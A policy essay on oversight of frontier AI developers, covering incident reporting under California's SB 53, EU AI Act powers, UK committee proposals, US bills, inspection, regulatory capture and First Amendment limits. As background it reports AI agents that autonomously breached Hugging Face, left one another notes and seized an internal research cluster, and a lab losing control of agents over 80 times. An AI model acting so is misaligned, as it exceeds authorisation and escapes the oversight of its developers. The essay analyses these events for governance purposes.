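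After the breach, Wiener said Newsom should have kept the original bill. He has a good argument on this point. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Its list of such incidents included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested. OpenAI might still have disputed how much the breach raised that risk, but it could not have relied on the absence of injuries.

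Newsom had promoted SB 53 as cutting-edge, according to Pho, but ARI's critical briefing, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough". The state's response to the breach was consistent with that assessment, since officials read the definition as written.

OpenAI took a stronger position than the governor. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask California to tighten the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development.

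The word "could" would make a large difference, because the duty to report would no longer depend on a death or a billion-dollar loss. The monitoring duty matters just as much, because a company cannot report what it has not detected, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. However, the proposed wording is about third parties, so it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the message boards or the agents' later takeover of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Outsiders had the least chance of discovering those events for themselves.

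Some people were sceptical of the request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported the view of Darren Kimura, a chief executive in the industry, that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb costs that OpenAI could afford. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection about cost applies much more to the monitoring and security rules than to reporting, because once a company knows about an incident, writing a short statement about it costs very little.

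Wiener may get to press for a stronger law in Congress. He won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in November, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

### What the attorney general obtained without a reporting duty

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI seven weeks later. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, as Smalley reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). This is the nearest thing yet to the count that Casar asked for in August.

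The state says it got little beyond the number. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) also reports Bonta as saying that the company had not given details of dozens of other incidents. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

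Even so, the episode supports the case for reporting duties. If the law had required a dated report of each loss of control, the state would have had more than 80 reports before it issued a subpoena. It would also have had reports from OpenAI's competitors, whose total numbers of incidents remain unknown. Bonta instead relied on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the public. The legislature wrote neither with AI agents in mind.

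### An earlier design for confidential reporting

Kolt and colleagues had proposed a broader system two years before the breach. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the design reflects some knowledge of developers' fears that disclosure could expose trade secrets, damage their reputations and give evidence to people who might sue them.

They dealt with trade secrets through "differential disclosure", sending different information to different recipients. Only governments would learn how a company trains its models and what training runs it is planning. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports. The experts and developers could get versions without the company's name, to protect its reputation.

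Under the proposal, each company that volunteered to report would pay a kind of bond at the start and get it back in stages as it reported in good faith. If reporting became compulsory, Kolt and colleagues wanted penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, public money for the officials who read the reports, and "safe harbors" that would shield companies from liability arising from what they disclosed.

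Several of these ideas are now law in California. Incident reports go to the government in confidence, access to information about internal deployment is limited even among officials, and a large developer can be fined for false statements. The legislature left out the safe harbour, the exchange of reports among developers, and the advance notice of training runs.

It also left out most near misses. Kolt and colleagues wanted companies to report harms "that did not materialize", and their list of cybersecurity incidents includes a system being used to enter a network without authorisation. That list would very likely have covered the Hugging Face incident. Aviation regulators also collect reports of near misses, because accidents are too rare to learn from on their own.

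California also used anonymity differently from what Kolt and colleagues recommended. They thought reports to competitors and outside experts should be anonymous, but that government bodies able to keep information secure should see the names. California's Office of Emergency Services does see the names, but the state's legislators get an anonymous version unless officials decide to forward a full report.

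### Employees who report

A company may wrongly or dishonestly decide that an incident falls outside the definition, and its own staff are the people most likely to know. SB 53 bars developers from punishing "covered employees" who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and each quarter show the disclosures to directors and officers, except any whom the employee has accused.

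The protection is fairly strong for those who have it. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop the punishment while the case is pending.

Few people have it, though. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who read the agents' notes would probably not qualify. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects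 people who report lawbreaking, so it is less useful to someone who has seen a danger that the company may legally keep secret.

Whether SB 53 protects a disclosure also depends on who receives it. The law gives special protection to disclosures made to the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues. It does not list legislators, journalists or independent evaluators. The dispute over the three safety employees whom OpenAI fired that autumn reportedly concerned material shared with independent evaluators.

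CSIS found that whistleblower protections were common in the frameworks it compared, but that New York's RAISE Act had none. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Putting the laws into practice

The basic choices about how to run SB 53 were still open in November 2026. Those that Ziosi and her co-authors list include which companies should be subject to such rules, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also say that California must make sure developers report enough about serious incidents and build its capacity to evaluate models. Their report is sympathetic to the law, and some contributors have since moved to bodies with a stake in it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser works at OpenAI.

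They describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check the companies' claims. But ARI argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The text of SB 53 supports ARI's position. The act requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way to receive incident reports and to review them. A report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The act gives the office no power to demand the logs behind that statement, question the engineers who wrote it, or enter their workplace.

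## The view that inspectors need a right of entry

California's officials have to take a developer's account of an incident largely on trust. People who favour inspection want officials who can go into the company, read the logs and question the engineers. They think a report is only as reliable as the check on it, because a company that expects no check can leave things out, or avoid finding them, at little risk. Legislators cannot do the checking themselves, because few of them could follow an agent's transcript and none has time to read thousands. On this view, they should set up a permanent body of specialists, give it a legal right of entry and require it to report to them.

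The outside review of the Hugging Face breach supports this argument. The three reviewers substantially revised their findings after each return visit to OpenAI. They could return only because the company invited them, while inspectors with a right of entry could have returned without an invitation.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The United States has had a strong form of inspection at its nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, usually stations at least two inspectors at each site, where they work every day. Its regulations require the operator to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the site's safety and security rules. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming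 unless the inspector asks them to.

Operators pay for most of this through fees, but the NRC chooses the inspectors and normally moves them to another site within seven years. It publishes most of their reports. A 1974 law also requires it to tell Congress about "abnormal occurrences", meaning events it considers significant for public health or safety. For each one, it must give the date, place, cause and any steps taken to prevent a repeat. California's legislators will get much less about AI incidents, since their yearly summary leaves out the companies' names.

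The equivalent at a frontier developer would be a small team of officials with staff passes. They would need technical access, but they could also attend meetings, read internal messages and talk to people in different parts of the company. In late May 2026 one team at OpenAI knew that agents were leaving each other notes, but the security leaders still did not know in early July. An inspector who talked to both groups might have made the connection without waiting for either to decide that the notes were worth reporting.

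### Supervising developers like banks

Bank supervision is another model, and the researcher Peter Wills has made the academic case for applying it to frontier developers. Bank supervisors deal with each bank continuously, whereas most regulators write a rule, wait for someone to break it and then impose a penalty. Supervisors read a bank's internal papers, meet its managers and can press it to change something that worries them before it has broken any rule. American law lets an examiner look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

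This approach suits a field in which nobody is sure what the rules should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of regulating frontier AI. A specific rule might require developers to test every model for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it goes out of date and encourages companies to tick boxes. A principle, such as a requirement that frontier systems be "safe and secure", lasts longer, but it means little until somebody competent judges whether a company has met it.

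They recommend that lawmakers begin mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build regulators' expertise. Officials could turn more principles into rules as they learn what works.

Schuett and colleagues set out seven assumptions behind this advice. One is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which hardly anyone in this debate denies. A more questionable one is that regulators, despite their limited expertise, are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. An official who could not write a good test for deception in a model may not recognise a bad one either. Access helps somewhat, because the official can ask the company's engineers what they would test if they had another month, and can compare different developers' methods. Schuett and colleagues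 accept that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a Substack post by oliritchie, also draws a comparison with banks. It argues that Britain under-regulated its banks before 2008 because doing so looked good for growth, and warns against building an economic revival on the products of a few American and Chinese AI companies without minimum standards. The example supports inspection less than it may seem to, because Britain's banks had supervisors before 2008 who did not prevent the crisis.

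### What British officials cannot check

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the fullest recent account of this problem in Britain on 18 November 2026. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, which means much of the pressure on the Labour government is coming from its own MPs. Five of the ten gaps the committee identified are about information.

The first of the five is the lack of any statutory power over access to models. If Parliament created one, a developer that skipped a British test, as Anthropic did in September, would be breaking the law, and the minister would find it harder to avoid telling MPs about it.

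Access alone would not establish whether a developer's claims about its safeguards are true, and the committee lists independent verification separately. AISI had access to GPT-5.5 but could not verify that the final configuration of its safeguards worked. To verify safeguards, testers need the version the public will use, enough time, and the company's test results to compare with their own.

The committee also found insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment. This may be the most important of the five, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test. A regulator whose powers began at a model's release would have had no authority to inspect OpenAI that week, or a few days later when agents took over one of the company's research clusters.

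The next problem is that developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release. Requiring it would put the burden of proof on them, as Proposition 65 did on polluters. Officials would no longer have to find the flaw in a model under time pressure, because the developer would have to persuade them that it had looked for flaws properly. The evidence would also give inspectors specific claims to check.

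The last of the five is mandatory incident reporting. Reporting and inspection strengthen each other, though people often present them as alternatives. Inspectors can use reports to decide where to look. If they find an unreported incident, they have evidence that the company broke the law, whereas without a reporting duty the incident would only be embarrassing.

The committee sees these measures as part of a larger programme. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for an AI bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions. It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and access to redress, and complained that no single body coordinates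 the many regulators that deal with AI. A regulator set up to address those concerns would need different staff from one set up to read agents' logs.

Neither a new regulator nor a stronger AISI would necessarily tell Parliament more. The Business Committee wrote that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". That is constitutionally sound, but it means MPs would get the inspectors' findings through the minister. In September and October 2026 Narayan knew that AISI had lost access to new models and did not tell MPs plainly. Inspectors would have given him more information without requiring him to pass it on. For MPs to benefit, the law would also have to make the inspectors report directly to Parliament, as the NRC reports abnormal occurrences to Congress. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*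 recommends making AISI an independent technical body, which would be a step in that direction.

### The government's answer

Governments normally have two months to respond to a select committee, so the formal reply is due in January 2027. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave an early indication of what it might say on the BBC on 6 December. He rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Companies in the United States and China develop most of these models, and he warned that Britain could lose access to them if it legislated alone. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the interview followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister.

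Reynolds worries, with reason, that a developer could respond to a British testing law by launching later in Britain, or not at all. But the EU already has a law that lets officials examine models, and the leading American developers still sell there, which makes it harder to argue that any such law drives developers away. Britain could not count on the same treatment, however, because it has about 70 million people and the EU has about 450 million.

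The same Labour government took a different position when Keir Starmer was prime minister. It agreed with a Commons committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. But the aim, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, was to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role", so even that statute might not have let AISI require anything of companies. By April 2026 ministers were less interested in legislation. When an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan pointed instead to regulation at the point of use.

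In October, however, ministers proposed something close to a right of entry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has said it will assess the protections proposed in the bill against the evidence it hears.

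It is unclear how this clause fits with what Reynolds told the BBC. This may be because a testing law would apply to every new model, whereas ministers could hold a discretionary power without annoying companies until they used it. But a minister would then have to decide to inspect a company whose cooperation he was also trying to keep. Nuclear inspectors are already on site, so their access doesn't depend on such a decision.

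Britain would also have trouble enforcing the power abroad, just as the Commons had trouble with Zuckerberg. An official with a right to inspect an office in San Francisco would still need the company to let them in. If the company refused, Britain could fine its British subsidiary or restrict its sales in Britain, but restricting sales would cause the loss of access that Reynolds fears.

### What the European Commission can demand

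The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It does this through its AI Office, and three articles of the Act set out what it can require.

Under Article 91 the Commission can request the technical documents that the Act already obliges a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It must explain why it wants the information and set a deadline. A panel of independent scientific experts can ask the Commission to make a request. The developer's lawyers may write the answer, but the developer remains fully responsible if it is incomplete or misleading.

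Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The panel therefore works as a fire alarm, but one made up of specialists, whose alerts officials are legally required to watch for. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

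Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with its obligations, or to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding.

Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for withholding information, giving a misleading answer, denying access or ignoring a required measure. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

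It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers. It does not have to announce a request for documents, and the Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting them. The powers may work mostly through private talks backed by the threat of a fine, and outsiders would see little of those talks.

None of the three articles lets officials into a developer's offices, though the EU has granted that power elsewhere. Its competition officials make unannounced visits to companies, and under the Digital Services Act the Commission can enter the premises of the largest online platforms, copy records and ask staff to explain their algorithms. When it requests information from AI developers, the Commission must describe what it wants. It could probably have obtained OpenAI's message board records under Article 91, but, like a congressional committee,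 it would first have had to know that the message board existed.

The Act also applies mainly to models that developers place on the European market, so a developer can argue that it does not cover a model kept for purely internal use. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale at the time, but most ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The Commission would clearly have authority over GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could dispute whether that authority extends to the unreleased model.

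In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see further difficulties in enforcing the Act. The Act divides responsibility between the AI Office and national authorities, and agents blur that division, which could delay urgent action. Supervising agents also takes deep technical expertise that governments are struggling to pay for. More fundamentally, they argue that periodic checks do not equip a regulator to oversee systems that act continuously. That is an argument for having inspectors on site, or at least giving them a live view of what the agents are doing.

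The Act requires the Commission to report to the European Parliament by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. Members can question the Commission in the meantime, but confidentiality rules protect source code and trade secrets, so members may well get the sort of answer the ECB gave them about individual banks.

### American designs

Congress could choose among several arrangements, and they differ most in who picks the inspector.

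Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who each wrote to OpenAI in September 2026, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a year earlier. Their bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers could not release a model without taking part, and would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Officials would run the programme, so developers could not choose a lenient tester.

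Congress has not passed the bill, which would give legislators less information than it gives the department. The department would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that draws on the tests, but Congress would not automatically receive the results for each model. The bill also uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so officials would depend on developers to say which models it covers.

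Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. It relies on outside evaluators, who would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one then before Congress. They also had reason to worry about the evaluators, since licensing gives officials a way to exclude incompetent or compliant ones. Without it, a developer that can choose its evaluator has an incentive to choose a lenient one. The court procedure makes this worse, because the government would have to prove an imminent danger with evidence largely from those evaluators. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the bill that would override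 state laws.

The third arrangement is already under way. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

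The companies hire the auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, no statute specifies what the auditors may see or entitles Congress to their findings. Companies also hire the accountants who audit their finances. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect those accountants. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to its independent directors, and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Legislators could impose the same conditions on AI auditors without building an inspectorate from scratch.

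Even under the present terms, the audits may help Congress indirectly. Committees have struggled to demand records they did not know existed, but a committee with subpoena power could ask for an auditor's report on OpenAI by name.

### Inspectors who drift towards the firms they watch

A long-standing objection to inspection is that inspectors come to see things as the company does. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Inspectors can be captured without taking bribes, because they spend every day with the company's engineers, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work there one day.

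Frontier AI seems especially prone to capture, because few people understand the models and the developers can pay them far more than a government can. AISI has still recruited well, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, despite paying less than the private sector. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture, as quoted in SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted stronger governance and transparency measures at AISI and its parent department to guard against this, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*. The House of Commons copy of Onwurah's letter about Matt Clifford's two jobs shows that she put the question more sharply, asking Narayan whether any conflict of interest would be too serious to manage by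 having the person step aside from particular decisions.

Capture is most likely when the company employs the inspector. The American aviation regulator let Boeing staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of respondents who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure.

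Government inspectors with full access can fail too. Resident inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. When workers discovered the damage in March 2002, only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure coolant. NRC staff had worried about cracks in reactors of this type and had wanted the plant to shut down for checks by the end of 2001, but they let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that they allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

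Defenders of inspection can reply that Davis-Besse is a reason to oversee the inspectors too. Congress learned how the NRC had failed because it had given others the right to examine the agency, including the inspector general, who works inside the NRC but also reports to Congress, and the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative body. In 2004 the General Accounting Office reported that the NRC should have caught the corrosion but didn't, partly because its inspections had given it an incomplete picture of the plant.

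Moving inspectors between sites is the other standard precaution, but its drawbacks would be greater at an AI developer than at a power station. A reactor changes little in forty years, so a new inspector can learn about it from the files. Anthropic had three new internal models between August and November 2026. An inspector who rotated out would take with her much of what the government knew about how the company worked, and her successor would have to learn it from the company.

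## The view that forcing more disclosure would do little good or some harm

Sceptics give four reasons for not forcing developers to disclose more. One is the risk of leaks, since an inspector who moves on from a developer takes its secrets with her. They also argue that nobody would make much use of the information, that the US Constitution rules out some of the demands, and that politicians would use their powers for party ends. Each reason could be true even if the others were false, and they do not all count against the same tools.

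### Reports that nobody uses

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require disclosure. They also surveyed studies of whether such laws work and concluded that the laws generally don't. In one of their examples, an Illinois statute uses a single sentence of about 70 words, which few borrowers could follow, to explain how lenders calculate interest when a borrower repays early.

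Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that too many things have to go right for disclosure to work. Legislators must pick the right information and describe it clearly. The company must interpret the rule, gather the data and present it fairly. Then the recipient must read the result, understand it and act on it. They also think that disclosure laws can drive out better regulation. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote more bluntly in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

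California's SB 53 gives the professors' argument some support. Its reporting duty missed the Hugging Face breach, and Newsom signed it after vetoing a more demanding bill, which is roughly what we would expect if disclosure laws drove out better regulation. A scholar discussing the professors' later book in The Regulatory Review agreed that disclosure usually fails, but saw this as a symptom of governments' failure to regulate the companies properly.

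Ben-Shahar and Schneider limited their argument to standard disclosures given to people with a choice to make, such as a borrower comparing loans or a patient considering surgery. The best reply is that an official who receives incident reports reads them for a living, can compare one developer with another and can ask what a vague sentence means. Another scholar, also writing in The Regulatory Review, thought the professors had ignored many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

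Disclosure can also change a company's behaviour before anyone reads the report, because the company wants to report better results. In November 2026 a federal appeals court credited studies finding that companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent when they had to report them, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Emissions are a favourable case because outsiders can compare a single number from year to year. They could do the same with a count of the times a developer lost control of its agents, though not with a long safety framework, but a developer could also lower that count by looking less hard for such incidents.

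The professors were writing about reporting duties, but unprepared readers are a problem for all four tools. A member without technical staff can just as easily fail to use a minister's answer, a million subpoenaed pages or an inspector's findings. Legislatures could hire people who understand the material, but if they won't, the sceptics are probably right that more disclosure would achieve little.

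### When disclosure counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts apply one of three tests to a law that makes a company publish something.

- Under *strict scrutiny*, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
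- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech, which broadly means speech connected with buying and selling. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a Supreme Court case of 1985, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome.

The outcome depends heavily on how a judge classifies the disclosure, and two courts differed sharply on this in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general every six months on whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The legislature later added the distribution of controlled substances. Companies also had to describe their policies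 on each category and count the posts they had flagged and acted on. Leaving something out could cost a company up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued. A district judge applied a lenient test and refused to block the law.

In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) accepted that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but held that the law went further by making companies reveal their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". When California argued that it only wanted transparency, Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He applied strict scrutiny and found that the state could have informed consumers with a less demanding requirement, such as asking companies whether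 they moderated a category of content without making them publish a definition of it.

The ruling blocked the requirements to report the definitions, the policies on each category and the counts. X Corp. had not appealed over the duty to post its terms of service, so that duty remained. The court did not decide whether the state could require platforms to describe how they enforce their rules, including when a human reviews an automated decision.

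Sceptics can point out that the court also blocked the requirement to report numbers. But a count of hateful posts depends on what the company considers hateful, which is a political question. Whether an agent reached the internet without permission is a much less political one. A legislature can therefore more confidently require a developer to report facts about safety than require a platform to describe its opinions on content.

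Risk assessments are harder to defend. In August 2024 the same court blocked part of a California law on children's online safety, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. According to AEI, that part would have compelled platforms to prepare detailed reports on the risk of exposing minors to "harmful" but lawful speech. Platforms would have given those reports to the attorney general on request, not to the public, so the First Amendment can still apply when a required report is confidential.

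Two rulings in 2026 dealt more directly with AI. One concerned California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products in "the marketplace of AI models", in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. But he used the intermediate test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief supporting California, so free-speech advocates do not all see these laws as a threat to free speech.

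The Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate disclosure laws on 9 November. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that business groups had challenged two laws they said would impose massive costs. A divided court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked a requirement to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, and a separate requirement to report climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished past emissions, which are facts, from predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, which they considered subjective judgements on a politically contested subject.

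None of these decisions is final, since each concerned only whether to block a law while the case continued. They still give legislators some idea of which duties on AI developers would be most likely to survive a court challenge.

| What a law might require | Closest duty that a court has considered | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| The date and facts of an incident | A company's emissions from its own operations | Allowed |
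| The sources and size of the training data | The same duty, in AB 2013 | Allowed, but xAI has appealed |
| The developer's existing safety rules | How a platform enforces its terms of service | Undecided |
| An assessment of catastrophic risk | Reports on climate risk and on harm to children online | Blocked |

SB 53 requires the first, third and fourth of these, and it does not appear to have faced such a challenge. If it were challenged, a developer could argue that an incident report to an emergency office has little to do with buying or selling, so courts should apply strict scrutiny even to a requirement to disclose facts. California could answer that preventing mass casualties is a more compelling reason than any it gave for the social media law, but it would still have to show that it had asked for no more than it needed.

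Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and not judgements. This would also make SB 53 work better, because developers would have less room to decide that an incident doesn't count. Legislators would lose the developer's own opinion of how dangerous its models are, which they would certainly like to have. But a committee can subpoena an assessment that the company has already written, and an inspector can read it at the office, without making the company compose anything. (Inspections have to satisfy a different part of the Constitution, which limits searches.)

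The free-speech argument therefore counts against only one of the four tools, reporting duties, and only in the United States. It may not favour developers in the long run, because the judges' suggestions for less restrictive ways to cut emissions included regulating emissions directly.

### Investigations for party ends

The majority party controls the committees that choose whom to investigate. Given the record of 2025 and 2026, sceptics have reason to fear that a subpoena power justified by AI safety would mostly serve other purposes.

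In February 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed eight technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, for their communications with foreign governments about regulating speech. The next month he wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. That November he subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported that Jordan wanted to know how OpenAI was dealing with governments over rules that he said could restrict what Americans say. He named the European Union, Britain and Brazil.

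Jordan did get documents from some of the companies about their dealings with regulators, and his staff used them in a report that July attacking the EU's rules for online platforms. It is unclear what OpenAI handed over, but a full answer would have given Congress information about the company's lobbying and compliance and very little about what its models could do or how it tested them.

On 8 May 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). Altman had invested $375 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and press reports said he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million more, at a price that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. Comer set a deadline of 22 May for a briefing from a senior legal officer and all documents since 2015 on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest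 policies and the committee that reviews them. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

The letter was not necessarily partisan, since a legislator could reasonably want to know whether the head of a charity-controlled company was steering its money towards his own investments. But Comer asked for no technical information. Two powerful committees pursued OpenAI in the nine months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and as far as the public record shows, neither asked about its safety testing.

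Subpoenas may also discourage the candid writing that makes subpoenaed documents valuable, a drawback that their defenders tend to overlook. Comer's letter cites press reports that some OpenAI employees had avoided an internal chat channel about the Helion deal because they worried that their messages "might wind up in court". If engineers come to expect that politicians will read their messages aloud, they may discuss an agent's strange behaviour only in person, leaving no record for a committee or the company's own security team.

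Defenders of subpoenas can fairly reply that a partisan motive doesn't make the information false, and that they worked well against Backpage, where the parties agreed. Hawley and Blumenthal, who are from opposite parties, also asked OpenAI for much the same records. But this shows only that subpoenas work when the majority wants technical information. The Democrats who take over in January 2027 will be just as free to choose a more rewarding target.

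This is mainly an argument against subpoenas and summonses. Members often ask partisan written questions, but these do little harm beyond taking up an official's time. A reporting duty applies to every developer, whichever party is in power. The risk with an inspectorate is somewhere in between, because an administration could send inspectors to a company it disliked, much as the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Fixed terms for the inspectorate's leaders and a published schedule of inspections would make that harder.

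### More places for secrets to leak from

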